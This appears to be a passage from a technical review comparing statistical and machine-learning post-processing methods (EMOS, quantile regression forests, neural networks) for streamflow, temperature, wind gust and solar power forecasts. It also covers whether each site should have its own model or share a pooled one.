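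A method's usefulness also depends on more than its scores. In their 2022 review, Papacharalampous and Tyralis list automation, speed and coping with patchy data among the requirements for forecasting at many sites, and say that simplicity can help users trust the forecasts. They also expect that results may change when the base model runs on forecast weather. The benchmark used observed weather, so it does not show how the learners would rank in a live flood-warning service.

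### Learned weights instead of equal ones

*Hydrological post-processing using stacked generalization of quantile regression algorithms* combined linear quantile regression with QRF and compared learned weights with equal ones, on the same number of American catchments and also with GR4J. The learned weights minimised the combination's interval score. The pairing makes sense because, in the benchmark, linear regression was strong in the tails and forests were strong in the centre.

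The weighted combination clearly beat both of its components, but Papacharalampous and colleagues found that it improved on the interval score of their equal-weight average by only up to 2%. When the record is short, the years set aside for learning the weights may be more useful as extra training data for the learners.

### Forests against a recurrent network

The neural network in the American benchmark was about as small as a network can be. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing quantile regression forest and mixture density long short-term memory models*, gave QRF a stronger opponent. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sequence one day at a time and carries a memory forward, so it can learn how today's error depends on the recent course of the flow. Theirs had 256 units and returned a mixture of three asymmetric Laplace distributions, each with the density

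$$f(y)=\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{s}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\rho_\tau(y-m)}{s}\right).$$

The exponent contains the pinball loss, and $m$ is the component's $\tau$ quantile. For each day, the network outputs $m$, $s$ and $\tau$ for every component, along with the components' weights. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 values from the mixture and kept 100 quantiles of those values, the same number they took from the forest.

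The study covered the basin of the Yalong, a river in southwest China, divided into 522 nested sub-basins of 100 to 127,164 square kilometres. The base model ran on three satellite rainfall products in turn. Both learners took its simulated flow for the same day and the previous nine days as input. They were trained on 2003–2010, validated on 2011–2014 and tested on 2015–2018.

The basin had only four gauging stations with usable records, so Zhang and colleagues ran the same river model on rainfall from gauges and used the simulated flows as the "observed" flows in all 522 sub-basins. The learners therefore corrected errors in satellite rainfall but not errors in the river model itself. Intervals trained this way would be too narrow for real flows, and the ranking of the learners might also differ.

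With flows scaled to lie between 0 and 1 in each sub-basin, the results were:

| Satellite rainfall product | Median CRPS, QRF | Median CRPS, LSTM | Sub-basins where QRF was better | Sub-basins over 60,000 km² where LSTM was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG-F | 0.0197 | 0.0199 | 65.5% | 24 of 27 |
| GSMaP | 0.0240 | 0.0241 | 54.2% | 27 of 27 |
| PDIR | 0.0287 | 0.0292 | 68.2% | 16 of 27 |

The medians differ by less than 2%, and in most sub-basins the gap was under 10%. The forest won more often, but the network had fewer very poor results. The forest was ahead in most of the 476 sub-basins under 20,000 square kilometres, and the network was ahead in the largest. This is not strong evidence about large rivers in general, because the 27 largest sub-basins almost certainly lie along one stretch of the main river and share most of their water. Two separate sub-basins of more than 60,000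 square kilometres would barely fit into a basin of about 130,000.

Which learner does better also depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues scored the mean of each predictive distribution by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares the squared errors with the variance of the observed flow. The network was better in nearly all sub-basins. Squared errors give floods much more weight than the CRPS does, and the forest underestimated high flows more than the network did. The raw forecasts overestimated flood peaks, while the post-processed forecasts from both learners underestimated them.

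On average over the sub-basins, the 90% intervals of both learners contained 100% of the reference flows. Calibrated intervals would miss one day in ten, so either the intervals were far too wide or the averaging hid the misses.

Before post-processing, the simulations driven by the GSMaP rainfall product were worse than those driven by the PDIR product, but afterward they were better. GSMaP overestimated the rain but followed its changes over time more closely. A learner can remove a steady bias, but it can't restore timing that the raw forecast lacks. The learners did no better with simulations from all three rainfall products than with those from the best product alone.

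The forest runs took about 6 hours in total and the network runs about 12, or roughly 10 and 20 seconds per sub-basin and experiment. The design probably put the networks at a disadvantage. Networks tend to gain most from large data sets, but each one trained on a single sub-basin because the graphics card lacked the memory for more. Each therefore had to fit about 260,000 weights to fewer than 3,000 days of data. The next section covers models that learn from many sites together.

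### Fitting the river model to the pinball loss

All these methods leave the rainfall-runoff model as it is and model its errors. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2021), in *Quantile-based hydrological modelling*, drop the second stage. They fit the rainfall-runoff model itself once for each quantile level, choosing the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the pinball loss of its simulated flow $M_t(\theta)$:

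$$\hat\theta_\tau=\arg\min_\theta\sum_t \rho_\tau\bigl(y_t-M_t(\theta)\bigr).$$

A toy model with one parameter shows the effect. Let the flow be a fixed share $c$ of the rain, and let five days with 10 millimetres of rain produce flows of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 millimetres. The fit at level 0.5 gives $c=0.4$, and the fits at 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.2 and 0.9. For a day with 20 millimetres of rain, the median is 8 millimetres and the 80% interval runs from 4 to 18 millimetres. The interval widens with the rain without a separate error model. But a share of 0.9 no longer describes how the catchment works, because the fit chose it only to put the simulated flow above most observations. The parameters of a real rainfall-runoff model lose some of their physical meaning in the same way.

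Tyralis and Papacharalampous applied the idea to 511 American catchments with GR4J and two extensions of it, GR5J and GR6J, which have five and six parameters. They fitted each model on 1982–1997 at seven quantile levels from 0.025 to 0.975, and again with squared error, then tested on 1998–2013. Over all catchments and levels, the median pinball loss of GR5J was 0.06% better than that of GR4J, and that of GR6J was 1.55% worse. The extra parameters did, however, improve predictions of the median. Hydrologists developed these models to simulate typical flows, and changes that improve those simulations do not necessarily improve predictions of the tails. Coverage was better at high quantile levels than at low ones, probably because the models simulate very low and intermittent flows poorly.

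The method needs no separate archive of errors, so forecasters can fit the model to every year outside the test period. However, each quantile level needs its own parameters and model run, and the quantiles can cross. The forecaster must also be able to refit the base model many times, which rules out a weather centre's ensemble. The predictors are limited to the model's own inputs, whereas a second-stage learner can use any variable with a record.

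Tyralis and Papacharalampous did not compare their method with post-processing, and they acknowledge that post-processing may do as well or better. Post-processing resembles boosting because a second model corrects the errors of the first. The scores in the two American studies are not comparable because the test years and reference forecasts differ. A fair test would give both methods the same record, letting direct fitting use all of it and requiring post-processing to split it between the river model and the learner.

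## How much do these methods improve weather and energy forecasts?

In the tests below, EMOS lowers the CRPS of a raw ensemble by roughly 10% to 35%, and the best flexible learners usually lower the EMOS score by a further 2% to 13%. That second gain depends mainly on whether the learner has informative predictors that EMOS lacks and on how many years of archived data it can learn from.

### What the extra predictors contribute

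Energy forecasters used quantile regression forests for wind power as early as 2007. Taillardat, Mestre and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts Using Quantile Regression Forests and Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, brought the method to ensemble weather forecasts. They corrected temperature and wind speed forecasts from the 35-member ensemble of Météo-France, the French weather service, at 87 stations and up to 54 hours ahead. To forecast each month of 2013 and 2014, they trained the forests on all the other months from 2011 to 2014. They trained ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) on the period that worked best for it, which was the whole archive with a seasonal adjustment for temperature and a sliding year for wind.

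Each station had two forests. One used 11 predictors: the month, two single forecasts of the variable in question, and summaries of its ensemble such as the mean, the median and the outer deciles. The other used more than 40 predictors, adding forecasts of variables such as radiation, rain and snowfall. The CRPS at two airports was:

| Forecast | Raw ensemble | EMOS | Forest, same variable only | Forest, other variables too |
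|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Lyon, 36 hours (°C) | 1.221 | 0.804 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Temperature, Paris-Orly, 36 hours (°C) | 0.851 | 0.694 | 0.703 | 0.671 |
| Wind speed, Lyon, 24 hours (m/s) | 0.858 | 0.765 | 0.759 | 0.735 |
| Wind speed, Paris-Orly, 24 hours (m/s) | 0.739 | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.613 |

For temperature, correcting the raw ensemble by any method gave most of the improvement. The raw ensemble at Lyon was much too cold: on average the observation ranked 76% of the way up the ordered members, compared with 50% for an unbiased ensemble. The forest's advantage over EMOS came from predictors other than temperature. With only temperature predictors, the forest was 3% worse than EMOS at Lyon and 1% worse at Orly. Adding other variables improved it by nearly 5% at both airports, enough to beat EMOS. Over all stations and lead times, the temperature-only forest scored about the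 same as EMOS, while the forest with the extra predictors scored consistently better.

The importance scores make physical sense. Infrared radiation, which governs how fast the ground cools, mattered more than sunlight for forecasts valid at 03:00 UTC, while sunlight mattered more at noon. On one night at Melun, with clear skies over snow, the larger forest assigned a higher probability to very low temperatures than the other methods did. Taillardat and colleagues present this night as an illustration and warn that single cases cannot be used to rank ensemble forecasts.

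The forest's advantage for wind speed is also attributed to its predictive distribution having no fixed shape. Over all stations combined, even the smaller forest had a clearly better CRPS than EMOS. EMOS used a truncated normal distribution for the square root of the speed, which fitted light winds poorly, and too many observations fell into its lowest bin. At Orly, however, EMOS was 4% better than the smaller forest.

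As in the rain test at Axams, the forest had far more predictors than EMOS (more than 40, compared with three), so the comparison does not show whether a forest beats a linear method that uses the same predictors.

### Temperature in Germany, with one year of data and with nine

Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, compared methods for correcting two-day temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble at about 500 German stations. They trained each method once on 2015 alone and once on 2007–2015, and tested it on 2016. Boosted EMOS, the forest and the larger networks could also use forecasts of 17 other quantities, including cloud cover, radiation and soil moisture. The networks were distributional regression networks that predicted a normal distribution. They were trained on all stations together, while the other methods in this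 table used a separate model for each station.

| Method | CRPS (°C), trained on 2015 | CRPS (°C), trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| EMOS | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Boosted EMOS with extra predictors | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Network without a hidden layer | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Network with a hidden layer | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Training on nine years of data instead of one did not improve EMOS, because one year is plenty to estimate its four coefficients. The forest improved by 15%, going from worse than EMOS with one year to 10% better with nine.

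Rasp and Lerch suggest that the forest did badly with one year of data because it cannot forecast temperatures outside the range in its training set. That limit affects only the hottest and coldest days, so it probably explains a small part of the gap. A shortage of similar cases seems to matter more. The forest predicted the observed temperature and had to learn from about 365 days, one temperature range at a time, that a forecast of 15 degrees goes with an observation near 15. EMOS captures this relationship with a single slope. A forest trained on forecast errors would start with that relationship and would probably need a shorter archive.

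Even with nine years of training data, the forest did no better than boosted EMOS, which is linear and used much the same weather variables. This supports the interpretation of the French results that most of the forest's lead over plain EMOS comes from its inputs. Another of Rasp and Lerch's tests also supports it. Adding a hidden layer did not improve a network whose only weather inputs were the mean and spread of the temperature ensemble, so these two inputs contained no useful nonlinear relationship for a flexible learner to find.

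With many predictors, the hidden layer did help, cutting the CRPS from 0.87 to 0.78. This is partly because the networks pooled the stations. A pooled network without a hidden layer can shift a station's forecasts up or down, but it cannot learn that cloud matters more in one valley than on a coast. Boosted EMOS can, because it fits a separate linear model for each station, and its CRPS was within 3% of the best network's. The network was statistically significantly better than boosted EMOS at 30% of stations and significantly worse at no more than 2%.

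The percentage gains depend on how carefully the researchers fit the benchmark. Rasp and Lerch also tried training EMOS only on days from the same season, which lowered its CRPS from 0.90 to 0.88. Using that version as the benchmark reduces the best network's gain from 13% to 11%.

### Wind gusts

Gusts are harder to forecast than temperature because they depend on small-scale turbulence and on the surroundings of each station. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* compared eight methods on forecasts up to 21 hours ahead at 175 stations, using the German weather service's 20-member ensemble with a 2.8-kilometre grid. The study trained the methods on data from December 2010 to the end of 2015 and tested them on data from 2016. A perfectly calibrated interval would have contained 90.5% of the observations.

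| Method | CRPS (m/s) | Coverage | Average width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.33 | 47.9% | 2.85 |
| EMOS | 0.95 | 92.5% | 5.94 |
| Boosted EMOS with extra predictors | 0.88 | 91.0% | 5.24 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.87 | 91.4% | 5.41 |
| Distributional regression network | 0.84 | 91.5% | 5.05 |
| Bernstein network | 0.84 | 90.4% | 4.94 |

Two other methods, like EMOS, used only the gust ensemble. One shifts and stretches each member separately. The other assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution except that higher forecasts go with higher gusts. They scored 0.97 and 0.98. Although the three methods work very differently, their scores were within about 3% of each other, and every method that used additional weather variables beat all three.

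All the methods in the table had roughly the right coverage after correction, so the differences in CRPS come mainly from sharpness. The Bernstein network's intervals were 17% narrower than those of EMOS. The flexible shape of its distribution contributed little to this, since the distributional regression network, which used a logistic distribution cut off at zero, had the same CRPS.

The forest and boosted EMOS were again nearly equal. The forest was significantly better in 35% of the combinations of station and lead time, and boosted EMOS in 33%. The distributional network was significantly better than the forest in 81% of cases and significantly worse in 5%. One of the three network types had the best score at 162 of the 175 stations. Most of the other 13 were in mountains or on the coast, where a model for a single station may capture local errors better.

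The networks had two advantages besides their architecture. They trained on all stations at once, and they used each station's altitude, position and past bias as inputs. Each forest trained on only one station. A forest trained on all stations did worse than the single-station forests, so the comparison was not unfair to forests, but we cannot tell from it how much of the networks' lead came from sharing data across stations.

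### Neural networks against a weather service's own method

Researchers often compare a new learner with plain EMOS, but weather services may already run something better. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes ModelMIX, a method that the German weather service developed for its warnings but did not run operationally. ModelMIX derives about 300 predictors from 56 forecast variables, corrects the gust speed with linear regressions, and then converts the result into the probability of exceeding each warning threshold. Primo and colleagues mostly studied the lowest threshold, 25 knots (about 13 metres per second), at 170 stations, with 2020 as the first test year.

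They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and the score splits into three terms:

$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The reliability term of the Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate days when the event is likely from days when it is not. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event occurs. Suppose strong gusts occur on 10% of days. A forecaster who always states 10% is perfectly reliable but has no resolution, and scores 0.09. Another forecaster states 50% on a fifth of the days and 0% on the rest, and gusts occur at those rates. This forecaster is also perfectly reliable but scores 0.05, and the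 0.04 difference is due entirely to resolution.

ModelMIX clearly beat plain and boosted EMOS, and the networks beat ModelMIX except in the first few hours. The networks' lead came mainly from better resolution. Their lead was small compared with the improvement of either method over the raw ensemble, so a linear system with hundreds of well-chosen predictors already achieves most of the improvement a network can.

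ModelMIX led in the first hours because it also used the latest gusts measured at the station, up to two hours after the start of the forecast. When Primo and colleagues gave a network the three most recent measurements, it slightly outperformed ModelMIX in those hours too. The measurements made no difference at longer lead times. Adding them to an EMOS model would probably also improve its forecasts in the first hours, so a comparison in which only one method has them is weak evidence about which learner is better.

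The base model changed several times between 2010 and 2023, including a switch to a new model in February 2021. For the second test, from July 2022 to June 2023, Primo and colleagues trained networks either on the new model's 17 months alone or on everything since March 2017, with yes-or-no predictors that marked the model version. Training on the longer archive gave slightly better forecasts despite the model changes. Plain EMOS, however, did better with only the data since the last change. It needs few training cases, and its standard formula doesn't include predictors for the model version. Pooling all lead times and both daily runs into one network made the training set 38 times larger but improved the forecasts only a little.

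### Correcting AI weather models

Since 2022, AI models trained on decades of past weather have begun to match physics-based models with far less computation. The AI ensemble that ECMWF runs beside its physics-based one is about ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

Kocsis and Baran compared wind forecasts from an AI ensemble and a physics-based one at 9,246 stations, before and after correction with EMOS. The raw AI ensemble's CRPS was 4.6% worse than the physics-based ensemble's at one day ahead and 3.7% worse at ten days. After EMOS, it was 2.7% worse at one day and 0.1% better at ten, and the physics-based ensemble was significantly better only up to day 4 and at day 15. EMOS also reduced the share of stations where the two ensembles differed significantly at one day ahead from 64% to 25%.

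A simple statistical correction can therefore remove some of the AI model's deficit. Kocsis and Baran attribute the deficit partly to the model's coarser grid, with cells about 30 kilometres across compared with about 9 for the physics-based model. Much of the mismatch between a grid cell and a mast is steady, and two months of data are enough to estimate it. The gap in the first few days probably reflects weather details that only the finer model contains, which no correction can restore.

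The ranking of the raw ensembles is uncertain. In its own evaluation for February to September 2024, ECMWF found the AI ensemble significantly better than the physics-based one in the tropics and over most of the northern hemisphere. Kocsis and Baran used a different set of stations and tested only 79 days, from mid-September to the end of November 2025. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026.

EMOS had a better CRPS than quantile regression up to day 7 for both ensembles, but the difference was significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression had better coverage and flatter rank histograms at every lead time. It was also significantly better at the 5% quantile throughout, and at the 95% quantile after day 7. EMOS evidently describes the middle of the wind distribution better than its tails.

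The short archive put quantile regression at a disadvantage. EMOS estimated its four coefficients from 60 days of data at each station separately. Quantile regression, with curves for three predictors at 50 quantile levels, had too many coefficients to estimate this way, so Kocsis and Baran sorted the stations into 100 groups with similar winds and forecast errors and fitted one model per group. An average group provided about 5,500 cases, but its model could not correct the peculiarities of any one station. Quantile regression also used only predictors from the wind ensemble, so it could not draw on other weather variables. Kocsis and Baran left out forests and neural networks because five months of data would not have been enough to train them. Their result supports EMOS when the archive is new and short, but is little evidence of how the methods would rank after several years.

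Longer archives are possible because an AI model takes little computing power to run over past years. *Improving Predictions of Convective Storm Wind Gusts through Statistical Post-Processing* (2025) used five years of forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an AI model by the Chinese company Huawei, to predict storm gusts in five regions of Switzerland. The corrected forecasts beat both a climatological forecast and a physics-based ensemble. The neural networks were on average 27% better than a simpler statistical model, a much larger gap than in the comparisons above. The physics-based ensemble was not post-processed, so the study shows the value of correcting an AI model but does not show that AI models are better for gusts. The AI model also started from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that is not available in real time, though earlier work suggests that this matters little.

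Mayer and colleagues cite two further studies, one of Norwegian stations by Bremnes and colleagues (2024) and one by Bülte and colleagues (2025), as evidence that AI and physics-based models may benefit equally from post-processing. Kocsis and Baran's wind results suggest a slightly larger benefit for the AI model, at least where its grid is coarser.

### Solar power

A solar power forecast usually starts with a weather ensemble. A chain of physical formulas converts each member's sunshine, temperature and wind speed into the output of a particular plant, accounting for panel tilt, shading, cell temperature and inverter losses. The resulting ensemble of power forecasts contains errors from both the weather model and the formulas.

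Mayer and colleagues corrected such ensembles for seven solar plants in Hungary, one day ahead and for every quarter of an hour. They trained on 2019–2022 and tested on 2023. The raw ensemble overestimated the output by 9.8% of its daytime average, and at no time of day did its nominal 96% interval contain more than about 67% of the observations. The CRPS is also a percentage of average daytime output:

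| Method | CRPS | Bias of the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 21.33% | 9.79% |
| EMOS | 18.95% | 5.19% |
| Boosted EMOS | 18.96% | 4.16% |
| Distributional regression network | 18.58% | 3.48% |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65% | 2.12% |
| Quantile regression neural network | 18.18% | 1.68% |

Every method used only the power ensemble as input, so extra predictors cannot explain the differences. Boosted EMOS, whose strength is selecting predictors, had almost none to choose from and did no better than EMOS. The distributional network, which can represent curved relationships, and linear quantile regression, which does not assume a shape for the forecast distribution, were each about 2% better than EMOS. The quantile network has both advantages and was 4% better than EMOS.

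The shape of the forecast distribution matters for solar power because output has a maximum for each hour. When a clear morning is forecast, the forecast output is already close to that maximum, so actual output can fall far below the forecast if cloud appears but cannot rise far above it. EMOS and the distributional network assume a normal distribution, and their intervals were narrow in these cases. The quantile methods kept a long tail towards low output, which made their intervals wider but better calibrated. Gusts and temperature have no such maximum, which fits the finding that methods without a fixed distribution shape improved those forecasts little.

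The best method reduced the CRPS by about 12% at one plant and by nearly 20% at another. Gains for single-value forecasts were smaller, at most 6.5% in mean absolute error and 5% in root mean squared error. Most of the benefit was in the uncertainty estimates, which matter to grid operators deciding how much reserve to hold. The study did not include forests. Mayer and colleagues add that methods with a fixed distribution may do better than their quantile networks when less data is available.

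### Correcting the weather or the power

A forecaster can correct the weather ensemble before converting it to power, the power ensemble afterward, both, or neither. Mayer and colleagues report that Horat, Klerings and Lerch (2025) tested all four options for solar power and found correcting the power forecasts the most promising. Phipps and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion for probabilistic wind power forecasts.

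Correcting the power removes errors from both the weather forecast and its conversion to power. Suppose the weather model forecasts 10% too much sunshine and the conversion overstates the output by a further 5%, perhaps because it ignores dust on the panels. When the plant produces 100 kilowatts, the forecast is 100 × 1.10 × 1.05 = 115.5 kilowatts. Correcting the sunshine still leaves a forecast of 105 kilowatts. Correcting the power removes the whole error, because the learner compares the forecast directly with the metered output. Adjusting sunshine and temperature separately before the conversion may also break the realistic link between them in each ensemble member, which the conversion relies on.

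Converting weather forecasts to power forecasts can, however, discard useful information. A wind turbine typically reaches full power at around 13 metres per second, so single forecasts of 14 and 20 metres per second both become 100% of capacity, although output is much more likely to fall below full power in the first case. A learner given only the power forecast cannot distinguish the two cases. Adding wind speed as a predictor solves this without a separate weather correction. For solar power, Horat and colleagues found only minor gains from adding weather predictors, and only a small advantage for machine learning over statistical methods.

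A new plant has no record of its output, so correcting the weather forecast may be the only option at first. Observations from a nearby weather station could train that correction until the plant has enough data of its own.

### When flexible learners beat EMOS

The table puts the main comparisons on one scale. Each percentage is the reduction in CRPS, and a negative number means a worse score.

| Test | Training archive | Extra weather predictors for the learner | EMOS against raw | Forest against EMOS | Best network against EMOS |
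|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Lyon and Paris-Orly | 4 years | Yes | 34% and 18% | 2% and 3% | Not tested |
| Wind speed, Lyon and Paris-Orly | 4 years | Yes | 11% and 15% | 4% and 3% | Not tested |
| Temperature, Germany | 1 year | Yes | 22% | −6% | 9% |
| Temperature, Germany | 9 years | Yes | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| Wind gusts, Germany | 5 years | Yes | 29% | 8% | 12% |
| Solar power, Hungary | 4 years | No | 11% | Not tested | 4% |

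Extra predictors are the most reliable source of improvement. Mayer and colleagues cite the 2023 paper on EUPPBench, a public benchmark dataset for post-processing, for the same view. The predictors must add information that the ensemble of the target variable lacks, such as radiation for overnight temperature. Boosted EMOS is a good way to test this because it can use extra predictors but needs less training data than a forest. If it does not improve on plain EMOS, a forest with the same inputs is unlikely to improve much either, unless the distribution has a shape that EMOS fits poorly.

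Whether a learner can use those predictors depends on the length of the archive. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) notes that additional inputs are easy to include in a network, but a more complex network has more weights and needs a larger training set. The German temperature results show that a forest with its own model at each station needs several years of data. A pooled network can manage with one year because hundreds of stations contribute cases, and in that test it was already 9% better than EMOS. With only a couple of months of data, EMOS is the safer choice.

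When an outcome has an awkward distribution, such as solar output near its ceiling or very light wind, a learner that assumes no fixed distribution shape can improve on EMOS even without extra predictors. Linear quantile regression may capture much of this gain. Checking individual quantiles is also useful, because EMOS can have the better CRPS and still be worse at the levels that matter to the user, as it was for the lowest wind speeds in Kocsis and Baran's test.

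## Should each site have its own model, or should all sites share one?

The better choice depends mainly on the learner. Simple corrections such as EMOS work best when fitted separately at each site, while neural networks work best with one model shared across all sites. The evidence for forests is mixed. Sharing a model did not help at German weather stations, but it helped a little in French river catchments.

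A local model trains on one site's archive, so it learns the forecast errors specific to that site, but from few cases. A pooled model trains on the archives of many sites, which gives it far more cases, including rare ones, but it corrects every site in the same way unless its predictors describe how the sites differ.

### When a site's own record is long enough

Suppose the forecast errors at each site scatter around the site's own bias with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the biases differ between sites with standard deviation $s$. A local model estimates its site's bias from $n$ independent days, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. A pooled model without any information about the sites applies the average bias everywhere, which misses a site's true bias by a variance of $s^2$. The local model is therefore better once the record is longer than

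$$n^*=\kappa\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 for the bias. For the 0.99 quantile of normally distributed errors, which is harder to estimate, $\kappa$ is about 14.

With $\sigma=2$ °C and $s=1$ °C, the local model needs four days of data to estimate the bias better than the shared model, and about 56 days for the 0.99 quantile. If site descriptors such as altitude explain three quarters of the variance between sites, it needs 16 and about 220 days. If the error also depends on the weather, only days with similar weather count toward these totals. Pooling should therefore help most with high quantiles, unusual weather and learners that estimate many things at once.

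EMOS has so few coefficients that local fits are clearly better than pooled ones. In Rasp and Lerch's test on German temperatures, EMOS had a CRPS of 1.01 °C with one set of coefficients for all stations and 0.90 °C with a separate fit at each station. Boosted EMOS also did worse when pooled, and in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* the local version was much better.

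A very short record can still make a local fit unstable. When Kocsis and Baran's 60-day training windows included an extremely high wind speed, the EMOS fit sometimes produced a large negative centre and a very large spread, so they added a penalty on large coefficients.

Sites can also differ in which predictors matter. *Random forests-based error-correction of streamflow from a large-scale hydrological model* (Shen, Ruijsch and colleagues, 2022) used random forests to correct simulated flows in the Rhine basin. Groundwater variables helped in catchments with large aquifers, while snow cover and surface water helped where snowmelt and large lakes govern the flow. A pooled model has to represent such differences as interactions between the site and the other predictors.

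### Groups of similar sites

A compromise is to sort the sites into groups and train one model per group. Kocsis and Baran did this for quantile regression. They described each station by 12 quantiles of its recent wind speeds and 12 quantiles of the ensemble mean's recent errors, then used k-means clustering to group similar stations. They repeated the grouping for every forecast date and tried between 20 and 500 groups before settling on 100.

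The grouping ignores location, so one group can include stations on different continents, but it requires recent observations from every station. Grouping by location or climate removes that requirement, but neighbouring sites do not always have similar errors. For example, the errors at a ridge station may be more like those on a distant ridge than those in the valley below.

### Station embeddings

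Neural networks can learn the differences between sites during training by using station embeddings. An embedding is a short list of numbers for each station, which the network adjusts along with its other weights and uses as extra inputs when forecasting for that station. Rasp and Lerch used two numbers per station and found that longer lists did not improve the forecasts.

In a network without a hidden layer, the forecast mean is

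$$\mu = w_0+w_1\,\bar x+w_2\,S+v_1e_1+v_2e_2,$$

where $\bar x$ and $S$ are the ensemble's mean and standard deviation and $e_1,e_2$ are the station's two numbers. The last two terms are constant for a given station, so they act as its own bias correction. The formula for the forecast's standard deviation has the same form with different weights, so two numbers are enough to shift both the mean and the spread separately at each station. All stations share the slopes.

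A hidden layer lets the embedding change the slopes too. For example, a unit could compute $\max(0,\,e+c-1)$, where $e$ is the station's embedding value and $c$ is the forecast cloud cover between 0 and 1. For a valley station with $e=1$, the unit returns $c$, so the forecast responds to cloud. For a coastal station with $e=0$, it returns 0 whatever the cloud cover.

| Model for German temperatures | Information about the station | CRPS (°C), trained on 2015 | CRPS (°C), trained on 2007–2015 |
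|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled EMOS | None | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Local EMOS | Own coefficients | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pooled network, no hidden layer, temperature only | Embedding | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pooled network, hidden layer, extra weather predictors | Altitude and position | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Same network | Altitude, position and embedding | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The third row comes within 0.01 of local EMOS, which also fits separate slopes for each station, so most of local EMOS's benefit must come from a simple shift at each station. In the last two rows, embeddings remain useful even when the network already has each station's altitude and position. They can represent local features that no descriptor measures, such as a sheltered thermometer.

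*Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024) describes this kind of joint training as common. It also uses an embedding for each lead time, while its linear model has separate coefficients for every station, starting hour and lead time.

An embedding does not always capture a station's peculiarities. With one year of data, the best network beat all other methods at 66% of stations, but local methods tended to win on the coast and offshore. The networks were also clearly worse than local EMOS at more stations than the other local methods were. Nine years of data reduced this problem, and the network was best at 74% of stations.

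### Local, regional and national forests in France

Forests have no embeddings, so a pooled forest relies on site descriptors to tell sites apart. Rasp and Lerch found that pooled forests were no better than local ones at German stations, even with only one year of data. In the wind-gust study, pooled forests were worse than local ones. In June 2026, El Ouahabi and colleagues reached a different result for rivers.

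Their forests corrected the rainfall-runoff model GR6J in 564 French catchments with little human influence. They were trained on 1990–2004 and tested on 2010–2021. They used 19 predictors that change from day to day, including rain, temperature, the simulated flow, GR6J's water stores and recent changes in them. They did not use recent observed flows, because the aim was to reconstruct past flows and project future ones, so the results do not carry over directly to short-range forecasting.

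El Ouahabi and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- 564 local forests, each with about 5,500 days of data and its own tuned settings.
- 15 regional forests, each for a group of nearby catchments with a similar climate.
- One national forest, trained on about three million catchment-days.

The regional and national forests also used descriptors of each catchment. The main score was the CRPS skill score relative to climatology, the distribution of flows observed in the training years.

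The national forest had a better skill score than the local one in 88% of catchments, and the regional forests did in 69%. The national forest's typical gain was about 2%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-site learning for error-correction and hydrological uncertainty prediction*, the median skill is 0.686 for the local forests and 0.706 for the national one. The CRPS therefore falls from about 31.4% to 29.4% of the climatological forecast's, a reduction of roughly 6%. This reduction is modest, but the best method in the American benchmark beat linear quantile regression by at most about 3.5%.

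Either form of pooling raised median coverage of the 90% interval from 0.87 to 0.89. The improvement was concentrated in catchments where the local forest was poorly calibrated, and reliability did not improve where the local forest was already well calibrated.

The gain in skill was also largest at high flows. The table shows averages over all catchments, with days divided into thirds by the median of the forecast distribution, which is known before the flow occurs:

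| Forecast flow | Skill, local | Skill, regional | Skill, national | Coverage, local | Coverage, national |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.914 | 0.919 | 0.921 | 0.848 | 0.871 |
| Medium | 0.792 | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.882 |
| High | 0.225 | 0.247 | 0.264 | 0.870 | 0.890 |

Pooling raised the skill by 0.039 at high flows and by 0.007 at low ones. As a share of the local forest's CRPS, however, the improvement was larger at low flows (about 8%), where little error remained, than at high flows (about 5%). High flows have much larger errors in absolute terms, and a local archive has the fewest similar cases for those days.

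High flows also show why the national forest beat the regional ones. The 90% intervals from both kinds of pooled forest had almost the same coverage, 0.89, but the regional intervals were about 16% wider than the local ones and the national intervals only about 3% wider. The national forest could use data from similar catchments anywhere in France, while a regional forest could use only those in its own region. The national forest also had the region as a predictor, so it could still give nearby catchments more weight where that helped.

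### What the site descriptors contribute

To test whether the extra cases alone explain the gain, El Ouahabi and colleagues also trained a national forest without descriptors. Its median skill was 0.691, compared with 0.706 for the national forest with descriptors, which was better in 80% of catchments. The forest without descriptors had almost the same skill as the local forests and slightly worse calibration, despite a training set more than 500 times larger.

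Tree depth suggests why catchment descriptors matter. If every split halves the cases, a local tree needs about nine splits to get from 5,500 days to a leaf of ten days, and a national tree needs about 18 to get there from three million. Completely separating 564 catchments would take about nine of those 18, leaving nine to split on the state of the river, as in a local tree. With descriptors, a national tree can therefore come close to a local model where a catchment is unusual, and combine catchments that behave alike. Without descriptors, it cannot directly tell catchments apart, so it mixes days from catchments with different errors.

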